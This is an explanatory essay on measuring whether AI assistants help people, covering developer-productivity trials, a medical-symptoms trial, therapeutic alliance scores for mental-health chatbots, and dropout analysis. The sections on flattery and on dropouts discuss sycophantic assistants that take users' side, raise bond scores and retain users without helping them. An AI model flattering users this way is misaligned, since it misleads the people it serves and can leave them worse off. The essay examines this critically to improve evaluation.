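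These results come from people using early-2025 tools on large projects they knew very well. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18% less time among the ten developers who had returned from the first trial (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less among the new recruits (15% less to 9% more).

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI, and AI halves the time for three of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI then saves 15 of the 100 hours, but the trial will show no saving if the developer holds back those three tasks.

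*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside analysis, tried to allow for the missing tasks and developers. It raised the estimated speedup from about 6% to 20% by using assumptions that deliberately favoured large effects. Such adjustments can't fix another problem, which is that developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

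Users' estimates are much higher. In METR's May survey (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, which would cut the time for a task by two thirds. Misjudgement doesn't explain the whole gap, because the respondents weren't the developers in the trial and tools had improved since the trial. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of how much AI had increased the value of their work, possibly because they knew about the first trial.

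Records of finished work are another way to check for benefit. Epoch AI analysed the code that engineers added to OpenAI's Codex project and found that, on a small but growing share of days, one person's output would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. This supports the view that AI now speeds up some work a great deal. But the study did not randomly assign engineers to work with or without AI, and the time estimates came from AI models.

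The first trial is still good evidence that people can misjudge a tool even after many hours of using it, but its 19% slowdown should not be cited as describing developers who use the tools of late 2026.

### Deciding what to do about symptoms

People who consult an assistant about a headache will usually have the assistant available next time too, so researchers have no reason to take it away before measuring the result. The measure of benefit is whether people make a better decision with the assistant than they would have made otherwise.

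In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues studied how 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom chose what to do about medical symptoms in 2024. Each participant imagined having the symptoms in one or two of ten written scenarios, chose one of five actions, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the best action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The others used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website.

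People who used a language model chose the right action no more often than people in the comparison group. Across all groups, about 43% of choices were right. People who used a model were also less likely to name a relevant condition. They named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high in the comparison group.

The models did much better alone, naming a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and choosing the right action in 56.3% when the researchers gave them the full scenarios. In conversations with participants, they mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of cases, partly because people left out information. In 16 of the 30 transcripts the researchers read closely, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Participants then often failed to pick out the right suggestion, perhaps because only about a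 third of the conditions the models mentioned were relevant.

Bean and colleagues asked participants whether they would recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes and how confident they were in their own choices, but not how much the model had improved their decision. GPT-4o's users were more likely than the comparison group to say they would recommend the models, although they had chosen no better. Their confidence was a better guide, because both it and their accuracy were about the same as in the comparison group, and participants in general were more confident when they were right.

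Counting right answers treats all mistakes alike, but staying at home with a brain haemorrhage is far worse than calling an ambulance for a cold. The researchers therefore also checked the direction of the errors, and every group tended to underestimate how urgent the symptoms were. People who are really ill might describe their symptoms more fully than people reading a script, or might be too frightened to do so.

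The models in this trial are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions. *SymptomAI* (2026) randomised 13,917 people to five versions of a symptom-checking conversation in the Fitbit app. Some versions instructed the assistant to ask follow-up questions. Clinicians then judged the assistant's suggested diagnoses. This usefully tests whether an assistant can get the necessary information from people, but it doesn't measure what they decided to do. In Bean and colleagues' trial, the models mentioned a relevant condition about twice as often as their users named one, so an assistant could suggest better diagnoses without its users making better decisions.

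## Alliance scales applied to assistants

An assistant that can produce the right diagnosis helps only if its user gives it enough information, understands the answer and acts on it. Therapists depend on the same kind of cooperation, which they call the alliance. *The Therapeutic Alliance in Digital Mental Health Interventions for Serious Mental Illnesses* attributes the widely adopted definition to Edward Bordin, who divided the alliance into agreement on goals, agreement on tasks and an emotional bond. For example, a man who has stopped seeing his friends may agree with his therapist on seeing them again (the goal) and on planning one outing a week as a sensible start (the task). If he stays at home instead, the bond makes it easier for him to admit it.

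A common measure is the Working Alliance Inventory. The original has 36 questions, and the short revised version, the WAI-SR, has 12, four for each part. People answer from 1 (seldom) to 5 (always). Here is one item from each part, with the name of an app, Wysa, in place of the therapist:

- **Goal:** "Wysa and I agree on what is important for me to work on."
- **Task:** "I believe the way we are working with my problem is correct."
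- **Bond:** "I feel that Wysa appreciates me."

*Engagement, Satisfaction, and Therapeutic Alliance With an AI Conversational Agent for Parents* reports that the short version is internally consistent (alpha above 0.80) and that its items fall into three groups. With human helpers, though, scores for the three groups tend to rise and fall together. *Structural and Convergent Properties of Structured Assessment of Protective Factors (SAPROF) Ratings* cites correlations of 0.70 to 0.86 among 317 men in treatment, so a single total score loses little information there.

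### Does a good alliance make people better?

Patients who report a better alliance tend to have better outcomes. *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2018) pooled 295 studies with more than 30,000 patients and found a correlation of 0.278 between alliance and outcome. The correlation was negative in only 2% of the studies, and in 23 samples of internet therapy it was almost the same, at 0.275. A correlation of 0.278 means that alliance accounts for about 8% of the variation in outcomes. If the scores follow bell curves, then out of two randomly chosen patients, the one with the better alliance would also have the better outcome about 59% of the time.

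Researchers have argued for decades about why patients who report a stronger alliance with their therapist tend to improve more. A patient who feels better by the third session has a reason to think well of the therapist, so early improvement may strengthen the alliance. Some people also get on easily with most others, and they may recover faster with or without therapy.

*Learning a Practical Psychotherapeutic Skill in Higher Education in Sweden* cites a meta-analysis in which differences in average alliance between therapists influenced outcomes more than differences in alliance between patients of the same therapist. In a study of a single assistant, all users in effect have the same therapist, so the study can compare users only with one another, which was the less informative comparison in psychotherapy.

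One way to find out which comes first is to measure alliance and symptoms repeatedly and fit two equations, known as a cross-lagged model:

next symptoms = a × current symptoms + b × current alliance + chance

next alliance = c × current alliance + d × current symptoms + chance.

If b is negative, people with a better alliance later have fewer symptoms than their current symptoms would predict. If alliance and symptoms are linked only because improvement raises alliance, b should be near zero and d should be negative.

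Hlynsson and colleagues fitted this model to 86 people in their trial of AI and human feedback. They estimated b at −0.11 (95% interval −0.22 to −0.01), while d was close to zero. A person whose alliance was 5 points better on a 30-point scale would therefore score about 0.6 points lower on the 68-point social anxiety scale in the next phase of treatment. They call the analysis exploratory and say the result would not remain significant after correction for multiple tests. A good relationship with the feedback's author is also unlikely to have reduced symptoms much, since people who got feedback did no better than people who got none. People who were getting a lot out of the course may simply have given higher ratings.

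This version of the model compares different people, so it can't rule out that those who bond easily also improve faster. Other studies compare each person's alliance with that person's own average. *The Reciprocal Relationship Between Alliance and Early Treatment Symptoms* (2020) pooled data on individual patients and found an "upward spiral" in the early sessions, in which better alliance and lower symptoms each preceded the other. Both sides of the dispute therefore seem partly right.

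Not every study finds this. In the review *The therapeutic alliance in cognitive-behavioral therapy for obsessive-compulsive disorder*, the recent studies that measured alliance and symptoms most often found no effect of alliance on symptoms. In three others, alliance seemed to help only by getting patients to do the exercises. *Whose alliance shapes whose appraisal?*, a study of clients and therapists in the Philippines, found that when clients rated the alliance above their own average, they later rated session quality higher, but their ratings of overall improvement didn't change significantly.

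Comparing people with themselves over time removes the effect of stable traits, but not the effect of events. Someone who starts a new medication may feel better and warm to the therapist in the same week.

### When therapy helped or harmed

Another way to test whether a treatment causes an outcome is to use an instrumental variable, which changes the treatment people receive but affects their outcome only through that treatment. Random assignment is the usual example, because a coin toss can affect a patient's symptoms only by changing how many sessions the patient attends.

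Goldsmith, Lewis and colleagues (2015), in *Psychological treatments for early psychosis can be beneficial or harmful*, applied the method to a trial of 308 people in a first or second episode of psychosis. The trial compared cognitive behavioural therapy, supportive counselling and routine care alone. Patients rated the alliance from 0 to 7 at the fourth session, and psychiatrists who didn't know which treatment each patient had received rated the patients' symptoms after 18 months.

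The researchers wanted to estimate the effect of attending more sessions and how alliance changes that effect. Random assignment alone can't separate the two, so they also used the fact that it led to different amounts of therapy, and different alliances, in different kinds of patient. Suppose patients at one clinic form better alliances than patients at another. The patients in routine care show how outcomes at the two clinics would differ without therapy. If therapy adds more at the first clinic, the researchers attribute the extra benefit to sessions and alliance. They made such comparisons by clinic, education, initial symptoms and how long the psychosis had gone untreated.

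With the best possible alliance, each additional session lowered the symptom score by 2.91 points (interval 0.90 to 4.91). With the worst, each session raised it by 7.74 points (1.03 to 14.45). For comparison, the two therapies together beat routine care by an average of 6.22 points. The model assumes a straight line between the extremes, so

change in symptoms per session = 7.74 − 1.52 × alliance,

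which is zero at an alliance of about 5.1. Taken literally, more therapy helped patients who rated the alliance above 5.1 and harmed those who rated it lower.

Goldsmith and colleagues call this the first demonstration that alliance has a causal effect on symptoms. That claim seems too strong. The method fails if, for example, education changes how much people gain from therapy through something other than sessions or alliance, and the data can't fully rule this out. Alliance scores were missing for 45% of the treated patients, and the figures for the extremes may describe very few people. Still, the study is a reason to be careful with an app that keeps prompting a distrustful user to come back.

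### Scores for chatbots

Researchers have given the scale to users of several chatbots, usually replacing "therapist" with the chatbot's name. Two of the best-known studies are *Evidence of Human-Level Bonds Established With a Digital Conversational Agent* by Darcy, Daniels and colleagues (2021), on the therapy chatbot Woebot, and *Evaluating the Therapeutic Alliance With a Free-Text CBT Conversational Agent (Wysa)* by Beatty, Malik and colleagues (2022). *Association between working alliance and treatment outcomes in a mobile health intervention* by Schläpfer, Barth and colleagues (2026) covers CanRelax, a relaxation app for people with cancer, with a chatbot coach named Lumy. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* by Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) covers Ash, a language model trained for mental health support. All scores in the table run from 1 to 5.

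| Chatbot | When measured | Bond | Goal | Task | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Woebot** (36,070 users) | Within 5 days | 3.84 | 3.25 | 2.99 | 3.36 |
| **Wysa** (1,205 users) | Within 5 days | 3.98 | 3.62 | 3.33 | 3.64 |
| **CanRelax** (117 users) | Week 4 | 4.04 | 3.46 | 2.79 | 3.43 |
| **Ash** (pilot study of 299 users) | Week 6 | 4.09 | 3.97 | 3.81 | 3.96 |

Every chatbot scored highest on bond and lowest on task. Users of both Woebot and Wysa gave their highest rating to the statement that they and the chatbot respect each other (4.20 and 4.40) and their lowest to the statement that the sessions had made it clearer how they might change (2.53 and 2.92).

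Darcy et al. and Beatty et al. both concluded that users' bond with the chatbots was comparable to the bond in human therapy, where one study of outpatients found an average of 4.0. But they compared only the bond scores, which were the chatbots' highest. The scores for human therapy came from other studies, which measured the bond later in treatment, and neither team tested the differences statistically.

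The people who answered were probably also keener than most. Darcy and colleagues invited 177,212 new users and analysed about a fifth of them. Beatty and colleagues invited 67,215 and analysed fewer than 2%, partly because they included only people with symptoms of anxiety or depression. Only 226 of these people answered again three days later, and their scores were not significantly higher, although Beatty and colleagues wrote in their summary that alliance improved. In both studies the chatbot itself asked users to rate their alliance with it, which may have made the ratings more favourable.

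The Woebot study's five authors all worked for Woebot Health, and at least one of the Wysa study's authors was affiliated with Wysa's maker. Several of the CanRelax researchers helped develop that app, but they worked at universities.

The most recent study of Ash, *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026), followed 1,284 new users for four weeks. Three of its four authors list an affiliation with Slingshot AI, the company behind Ash. The study measured alliance with a single goal item, on whether the user and Ash were working towards goals they had agreed on. The average score rose from 3.38 after the first session to 3.64 (d = 0.20). Sleep, relationships and satisfaction with life improved by similar amounts.

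The study had no comparison group, so these improvements could have the same causes as those of the Stockholm patients who were still waiting for treatment. It also included only people who answered both questionnaires, and at least half of them had used Ash on 19 or more of the 28 days. Users who found that Ash ignored their goals had probably left. A single item about goals also doesn't measure whether people agreed with Ash's methods or felt any bond with it.

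### Do these scores predict improvement?

In the pilot study of Ash, people with a better alliance at week 2 had fewer symptoms at week 6. Alliance accounted for 9% of the variation in depression and 11% in anxiety, close to the 8% in human therapy. But some users may already have felt better by week 2, and without a comparison group the study can't show whether Ash helped any of them.

Schläpfer and colleagues had stronger evidence of benefit, because an earlier analysis of their randomised trial had found that CanRelax reduced distress compared with a waiting list. They correlated alliance at week 4 with distress at week 10, adjusting for initial distress, age, sex and expectations. The correlation was −0.20 for task, −0.19 for goal and −0.10 for bond, and only the first two were significant.

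This difference is uncertain. With 117 people, the interval for bond runs from −0.27 to 0.09, so bond could matter as much as the other two. At least a quarter of users gave the maximum bond score of 5, so the scale couldn't distinguish between them. In addition, the bond items were about Lumy, while the task and goal items were about the app. But Schläpfer and colleagues cite several other studies of digital treatment in which agreement on tasks predicted outcomes better than bond did.

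*Conceptual Invariance, Trajectories, and Outcome Associations of Working Alliance* compared online programs that offered no human support, support by text or support by video. Higher and faster-growing alliance predicted fewer symptoms with video support, but alliance was not consistently linked to symptoms in the other two types of program, which are closer to what an assistant offers.

A high score doesn't show that a treatment works, either. *Anna vs. Judith* (Hlynsson, Mechler and colleagues, 2026) randomised 102 people with social anxiety to one of two AI therapies or a waiting list. Users rated the alliance at about 22 out of 30 after one week and 25 after four, and their satisfaction averaged between 25 and 26 out of 32. Yet neither therapy did significantly better than the waiting list at the end of treatment (d = 0.43 and 0.18), though one did a month later. With 34 people per group,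 the trial could easily have missed a real benefit, but the alliance scores could not have shown whether there was one.

### When there is no one to appreciate the user

Wysa's software selects each reply from a set that staff wrote in advance, a process that involves no appreciation of the user. Users still gave the item "I feel that Wysa appreciates me" an average rating of 3.95.

Some users may have meant that Wysa has feelings about them. Others may have been describing the tone of the replies, which read as if written by someone who appreciated them, or reporting their own fondness for the app. One user told Wysa that it had no emotions and yet went out of its way to help people. Someone who thinks like that could sincerely answer either 1 or 5. *A bridge, not a destination* mentions that users may project the relationship onto the system.

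The item measures whether clients feel appreciated, and they can be wrong about this even with a human therapist. But a therapist who does appreciate a client may also think about the case between sessions or put up with a difficult month. A high score for a therapist may partly reflect such things, whereas a high score for Wysa reflects well-written replies. So although 3.98 and 4.0 are almost the same, we can't conclude that the two groups have the same kind of relationship.

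The goal and task items carry over better than the bond items because researchers can check them against the transcript. If a user says they agreed on a goal with the assistant, the transcript should contain one. For the bond items, researchers could interview a few dozen users about why they chose their answers, or reword the items to describe what users can observe, such as "The assistant's replies are respectful".

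### Could flattery raise the score?

A sycophantic assistant might get a high bond score without helping its users. In the closest test so far, by Ibrahim and colleagues, a sycophantic assistant scored higher on emotional and esteem support but did not leave its users better off. Both kinds of support resemble what the bond items measure, so flattery would probably raise bond scores too.

In the invented trial, suppose the sham flatters its users and the assistant doesn't.

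| | Bond | Goal | Task | Total | Improvement on the PHQ-9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Assistant** | 3.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.43 | 6 points |
| **Sham** | 4.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.50 | 5 points |

As with the satisfaction ratings, the sham scores higher even though its users improved less. But here the separate scores show that its lead comes entirely from the bond.

*Like a Therapist, But Not* (Aghakhani and Rezapour, 2026) gives evidence that task, goal and bond can diverge in practice. The study collected 5,126 Reddit posts that described or asked about using AI for emotional support, from 47 mental health communities. Language models labelled each post for task, goal, bond and the writer's overall sentiment towards the AI. The researchers left out neutral posts and measured how strongly each part was associated with sentiment, using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect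 association). The value was 0.93 for task, 0.79 for goal and 0.12 for bond. Writers who described a strong bond but were unhappy with the AI often reported becoming too attached to it.

Aghakhani and Rezapour measured sentiment, and they state that their study doesn't evaluate mental health outcomes. The figures for task and goal are also partly circular. A post counted as aligned on task if the AI was helping with something therapeutic, such as coping or reflection, and people who write that an AI is helping them will nearly always sound positive about it. The result for bond is more informative, because it suggests that people can feel close to an assistant and still be unhappy with it.

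Reporting the parts separately won't identify every sycophantic assistant, because two of the three parts measure agreement. Suppose a user who has quarrelled with a friend wants help getting an apology. A sycophantic assistant adopts that goal at once, and the user can truthfully report that they agree on what to work on. A good therapist might ask the same person whether the apology matters more than the friendship, and might get a lower score that week. *From Alliance to Nexus* points out that alliance in therapy "does not mean permanent harmony". Therapists sometimes have to challenge their clients, and the resulting temporary worsening of the alliance is called a rupture.

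On one bond item, users rate whether the helper cares about them even when they do things it doesn't approve of. Users of an assistant that approves of everything have never seen how it treats them when it disapproves, but they would probably still rate this item a 5.

Van Swearingen and colleagues looked for one possible effect of flattery by asking Ash's users whether they had special abilities that others lack. The average answer stayed at about 2.2 out of 4, which is mildly reassuring. But people can come to think too well of their own side in a quarrel without believing that they have special abilities.

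### Using the scale in a trial

The scale is still worth including in a trial, as long as researchers treat alliance as a possible reason an assistant works and never as evidence that it does. Lagerberg, Boswell and colleagues (2024), in *Does Practice Make Perfect?*, tested a training course for therapists by its effect on patients' alliance ratings, because following each patient's symptoms was beyond the study's scope. They call the lack of symptom data a major limitation. The course didn't raise alliance, but a positive result would also have been hard to interpret without that data.

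Suppose a new design raises alliance by half a standard deviation. Even if the whole correlation of 0.278 between alliance and outcome is causal, symptoms would improve by only 0.5 × 0.278 = 0.14 standard deviations, or 0.7 points on the PHQ-9. If the design raises only the bond, and only agreement on tasks affects symptoms, symptoms wouldn't improve.

Alliance can explain an improvement only if it came first, so it matters when researchers measure it. Goldsmith and colleagues used the fourth session, which was late enough for an alliance to have formed and early enough that the rating wasn't an indirect measure of the outcome. With an assistant, the end of the first week might work if researchers also measure symptoms then and adjust for any change so far. They should collect the alliance ratings on a separate web page, so that the assistant doesn't collect ratings of itself, and should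 collect them from the sham group too.

Researchers can then estimate how much of the benefit is due to alliance. If the assistant raises agreement on tasks by 0.5 points compared with the sham, and each extra point of agreement goes with 0.8 points more improvement on the PHQ-9, then 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 points of the assistant's 1-point advantage would be due to agreement on tasks. Randomisation protects the 0.5 estimate from confounding, but the 0.8 estimate could still be biased because people who agree with their assistant may differ in other ways. Researchers who want a firmer answer can randomise the suspected cause, which is much easier with software than with therapists. For example, one version could explain why it suggests each exercise while another suggests the same exercises without explanation.

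The scale also needs new items about disagreement and repair. Existing questionnaires offer a start, such as the Agnew Relationship Measure, which also covers openness and the client's own initiative. For an assistant, the items could include:

- The assistant tells me when it thinks I am mistaken.
- When I disagree with the assistant, it considers what I say without simply giving in.
- When the assistant misunderstands me, we manage to sort it out.

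Users have many chances to judge the last one. Some of Wysa's users told it "You don't get it", and people in the trial by Hlynsson, Mechler and colleagues complained that the AI forgot what they had told it. Users who have never disagreed with their assistant should be able to say so, because that answer is itself informative.

Such items should be tested before anyone relies on them. Researchers could randomise users to a candid or a sycophantic version of the same assistant and give both groups the old and new items after a week. If the new items work, the candid version should score higher on them, even if it scores lower on bond. Researchers should also check the transcripts to confirm that the candid version did disagree with users. They could then check which items best predict how users are doing two months later.

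## Dropouts and missing data

Researchers who follow up with users after two months have to account for dropouts, who usually make up about a quarter of participants in trials of mental health apps. People who stay often differ from those who leave, so measuring only those who stay can give the wrong answer, even in a randomized trial.

### Three ways of leaving

"Dropout" can mean that a user stopped using the assistant, skipped the final questionnaire, or withdrew from the study and asked the researchers not to contact them again. Someone who uses the assistant every day may ignore the emailed questionnaire, and someone who gave up on the assistant in the first week can still fill in the PHQ-9 in the eighth. The researchers need that person's score as much as anyone else's. *Estimation of Treatment Policy Estimands for Continuous Outcomes* recommends treating the end of treatment and withdrawal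 from follow-up as separate events, and encouraging people who have stopped treatment to keep providing data.

*Participant and trial characteristics reported in predictive analyses of trial attrition* reports that, in one review of 54 depression trials, 17.5% of patients left treatment and 19.9% left the study. These two rates can differ much more in trials of apps. *Rates of Attrition and Dropout in App-Based Interventions for Chronic Disease* notes that randomised trials tended to count people as users unless they had abandoned the app entirely, although many had barely opened it.

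Psychotherapy researchers disagree about what counts as dropping out. *Client predictors of therapy dropout in a primary care setting* describes definitions based on the number of sessions attended, stopping before recovery, and stopping without the therapist's agreement. People who use an AI assistant have no set number of sessions and no therapist to agree that they should stop, so researchers studying assistants have to choose their own definition, preferably before they see the data.

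### How many leave, and who they are

Three large meta-analyses of psychotherapy found average dropout rates of 19.7%, 20.6% and 26.2%, according to *Drop‐out rates in animal‐assisted psychotherapy*. Rates in chatbot trials are similar. Jabir, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Attrition in Conversational Agent–Delivered Mental Health Interventions*, pooled 41 trials and found that 21.8% of the people given a chatbot did not complete the assessment at the end of treatment. The figure was 18.1% in trials of up to eight weeks and 26.6% in longer ones.

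*Digitally managing depression* reports that a fully online trial of a depression app lost 49.8% of its participants by week 8, most of them in the first two weeks. Paid online panels lose far fewer people, which is why the trial of GPT-4o's advice kept about 95% of its participants.

People given a mental health app drop out of trials more often than people in the comparison group. *Identifying what works in mental health apps through meta-regression analyses* (Kraiss, Fiß and colleagues, 2026) found average dropout of 28.0% in the app groups of 169 trials and 23.7% in the comparison groups. This may be partly because people on a waiting list are still hoping to get the app.

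*Effectiveness of Topic-Based Chatbots on Mental Health Self-Care and Mental Well-Being* reports a trial that assigned 140 adults to a set of chatbots and 145 to a waiting list. After a month, 102 of the chatbot users (73%) and 132 of the people on the waiting list (91%) were still answering questionnaires. Those who dropped out had worse symptoms at the start, with an average PHQ-9 depression score of 9.6 compared with 7.0 among those who stayed, and the gap in anxiety was wider. Nobody knows why they left, because the researchers did not run an exit survey. In the workplace trial reported in *Effectiveness and Lessons Learned From an Occupational E-Mental Health Intervention*, the people who left also had more depression, anxiety and stress at the start.

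Some participants may drop out because their mood has improved and they no longer see a need for the assistant or for questionnaires about mood. So researchers can't assume that the people who leave are always the worst off, or that they know in which direction dropout has biased their results.

### What happens if researchers count only the finishers

Suppose 60 of the assistant's 200 users leave the invented trial before the end, compared with 20 of the sham's users. The table shows improvements on the PHQ-9. It includes the improvements of users who left, which the researchers would not normally see.

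| | Finishers | Leavers | Everyone randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assistant** | 7.5 points (140 people) | 2.5 points (60 people) | 6.0 points |
| **Sham** | 5.3 points (180 people) | 2.3 points (20 people) | 5.0 points |
| **Difference** | 2.2 points | 0.2 points | 1.0 point |

In an analysis of only the people who finished, the assistant's advantage is 2.2 points (d = 0.44), more than twice its true advantage of 1 point. People who dropped out did about equally badly in both groups, but three times as many dropped out of the assistant group, so more low scores were missing from its average.

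The bias reverses if the assistant under test tends to keep people it isn't helping. Suppose a trial compares a flattering assistant with a candid one. In each group, 140 people improve by 7.5 points and 60 by 2.5, so both assistants produce an average improvement of 6 points. The 60 people who barely improve with the candid assistant get tired of it and leave, but their counterparts stay with the flattering one because it is pleasant. Among finishers, the average improvement is 7.5 points with the candid assistant and 6 with the flattering one. Even if the flattering assistant had helped everybody by one point more, its average would still be half a point lower.

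A company that judged the same two assistants by retention would reach the opposite conclusion, because the flattering one kept all its users and the candid one kept 70%. Both conclusions would be wrong. The example is invented but plausible, since people in the quarrel experiments were more eager to return to the assistant that took their side.

### Intention-to-treat analysis

The standard protection against bias from dropouts is intention-to-treat analysis. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guidance that accompanies the main reporting standard for randomised trials, defines it as an analysis that includes everyone who was randomised and keeps them in their assigned groups. Someone assigned to use the assistant still counts as part of the assistant group even if they never open it.

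The analysis includes people who were assigned to the assistant but never used it, even though it can't have helped them, because researchers can't remove the matching people from the sham group. Nobody knows which of the sham's users would have ignored the assistant. If researchers remove people from only one group, or different kinds of people from each, the groups are no longer comparable. A per-protocol analysis, which includes only people who used the treatment as planned, has this problem.

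Intention-to-treat analysis, which counts everyone assigned to each treatment, tends to shrink differences between treatments, because people who stop using either one then live in much the same way. It is therefore a cautious choice for a trial meant to show that an assistant is better than something else, but a less cautious one for a trial meant to show that an assistant is no worse than a therapist, since the two would look alike if many people in both groups neglected their treatment.

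*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* notes that many trials lack outcomes for more than 10% of participants, and that an analysis that leaves these people out is not strictly intention-to-treat. The intention-to-treat label is therefore weak evidence that a trial dealt with missing outcomes. In Kraiss and colleagues' review, 67% of the trials reported following intention-to-treat principles, but only 47% had a low risk of bias from dropout.

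### Estimating the missing scores

To include people with no final score, researchers have to estimate it or use a model that does so implicitly. Whether this works depends on why the scores are missing.

In the easiest case, scores are missing for reasons unrelated to the participants, such as a server failure. The participants whose scores remain are then a random sample of everyone in the trial, and the trial loses only precision.

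Data are "missing at random" if the chance that a score is missing depends only on things the researchers have recorded. The name is misleading, because people may leave for definite reasons. Suppose the researchers measure everyone in the second week, and users who haven't improved by then are more likely to leave. If the users who leave fare the same afterwards, on average, as users with the same second-week score who stay, the researchers can estimate the missing outcomes from the scores of those who stay.

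Data are "missing not at random" if the chance that a score is missing depends on the score itself, even after researchers account for everything they recorded. For example, two users may have the same score in week 2, but one has a terrible week 3 and deletes the app before reporting a score. Researchers can't tell from the trial's data how often this happened, because the evidence would be in the missing scores.

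The invented trial shows how far recorded information can help. Suppose that by week 2, half of the assistant's 200 users have started to improve. Of these 100, 90 finish the trial, with an average improvement of 9 points. Of the other 100, only 50 finish, with an average of 4.8. Giving each leaver the average for their own half yields

(10 × 9 + 50 × 4.8) ÷ 60 = 5.5 points

for the leavers, and 6.9 for the group as a whole. This is closer to the true 6.0 than the finishers' 7.5, but it is still too high, because the leavers actually improved by only 2.5. They did worse than their early scores predicted.

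Researchers usually make such estimates in one of two ways. A mixed model estimates how each group's average score changes over time and how far each person's scores differ from that average. It uses every score each person provided, so someone who leaves after three weeks still contributes three weeks of scores. In the trial of topic-based chatbots, the average PHQ-9 score among users who answered fell by 0.95 points in a month, from 7.80 to 6.85. The mixed model estimated a fall of only 0.50 points, because much of the apparent improvement came from people with high scores dropping out. The model showed no difference from the waiting list at one month.

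Multiple imputation fills in each missing score with a plausible value, including some random variation, and repeats this perhaps 20 times to make 20 complete datasets. The researchers analyse each dataset separately and average the results. They then work out the uncertainty as

total variance = average variance within datasets + (1 + 1/m) × variance between datasets,

where m is the number of datasets. If the variance within datasets is 0.25 and the variance between them is 0.06, the total for 20 datasets is 0.25 + 1.05 × 0.06 = 0.313. The standard error rises from 0.50 to 0.56 points, which reflects the fact that some of the scores are guesses.

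In their usual form, both methods assume that data are missing at random. That assumption becomes more believable as researchers record more about why people leave. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* quotes a trial whose imputation model included the number of vitamin doses each person had taken. Researchers can get similar information from an assistant's logs, which show whether a person's use was declining before they stopped answering questionnaires.

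An older method, last observation carried forward, uses a person's last known score as the final one. Drug trials long relied on it, but *Digital therapeutics for mental health* reports that mixed models and other methods have increasingly replaced it. It treats a guess as a measurement and assumes that people stay exactly as they were when they left. This is rarely true, since some people relapse after leaving and others recover without help. In the trial of the break-up chatbot *overit*, the people who only filled in surveys kept recovering for weeks, so carrying forward their early scores would have made it look as if they had stopped improving.

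### How wrong would the estimates have to be?

Researchers can't check whether data are missing at random, but they can use a tipping-point analysis to find how badly that assumption would have to fail to overturn their conclusion. ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), a guideline from the international council that sets common standards for drug trials, mentions this analysis as one way to test how robust a result is.

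In the invented trial, the researchers know only the average improvement among participants who finished, which was 7.5 points with the assistant and 5.3 with the sham. They first assume, in the sham's favor, that its dropouts improved as much as its finishers. They then lower the assumed improvement of the assistant's 60 dropouts in steps.

| Assumed improvement of the assistant's leavers | Assistant's average | Advantage over the sham |
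|---|---|---|
| 7.5 points | 7.5 points | 2.2 points |
| 5.3 points | 6.8 points | 1.5 points |
| 2.5 points | 6.0 points | 0.7 points |
| 0.2 points | 5.3 points | None |

The advantage vanishes only if the assistant's leavers improved by about 0.2 points. To find this tipping point, set the assistant's average equal to the sham's:

(140 × 7.5 + 60 × x) ÷ 200 = 5.3, so x = 0.17.

Similar people on a waiting list would have improved by 2 points, so an improvement of only 0.2 would be remarkably bad. It would mean that the assistant had harmed the people who dropped out, or that those who dropped out were the people least likely to improve. The researchers can be fairly confident that the assistant did better than the sham on average.

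It is less certain that the advantage is statistically significant. It stops being significant if the people who dropped out are assumed to have improved by less than roughly 3 to 4 points, depending on how the analysis handles uncertainty, and their true improvement was 2.5 points. A report of this trial should therefore give both tipping points.

The method still requires judgement about which assumptions are plausible. A trial of hip treatment quoted in *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* tested its result by assuming that the missing patients' outcomes were up to 9 points worse than predicted. Its researchers also used 9 points as the smallest difference that matters to patients. Choosing the range in advance prevents researchers from stopping just short of the point where their result would no longer hold.

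### The effect of being offered an assistant and the effect of using it

Two trials can both report an intention-to-treat analysis and still estimate different treatment effects. *Using the ICH estimand framework to improve the interpretation of treatment effects* (Heinrich, Zagorscak and colleagues, 2025) describes two hypothetical trials of the same online program for depression. One measures symptoms only while people are using the program, and estimates the final scores of those who stop. The other measures everyone's symptoms after eight weeks, whether or not they stopped.

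The first trial has symptom data only from people who keep using the program, so it estimates the scores of those who leave as if they had kept using it too. Its result describes what would happen if everyone could somehow be made to continue, whereas the second trial's result describes what happens when people are free to stop. Developers whose assistant asks for mood ratings in its own chat window are in the same position as the first trial, perhaps without noticing, because they get no ratings from people who stop using the assistant.

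A trial's estimand is the exact effect it is meant to estimate. ICH asks researchers to define it before designing the trial, by specifying the treatments, the population, the outcome and the summary measure, such as a difference between averages. They also have to say how they will handle "intercurrent events", which happen after treatment begins and affect what the outcome means or whether it exists. Stopping use of the assistant and starting therapy elsewhere are intercurrent events, whereas a skipped questionnaire is missing data.

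People mostly want to know either the effect of offering an assistant or the effect of using it. A health service deciding whether to give patients free access needs the effect of offering it, which takes into account that many patients will abandon it. In the invented trial, that effect is 1 point. A person who intends to use the assistant every day would rather know the effect of using it.

The effect of the offer is easier to estimate, because it requires only final scores from everyone, whatever they did. Heinrich and colleagues think it is the natural choice for online programs, whose users decide how much to do. It also includes the effects of anything people do instead, such as seeing a therapist. If the sham's users get frustrated and find a therapist, while the assistant's users feel they have talked enough, the two groups may end up with similar scores. That result would be correct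 for the offer, but it could hide a benefit from the assistant's conversations.

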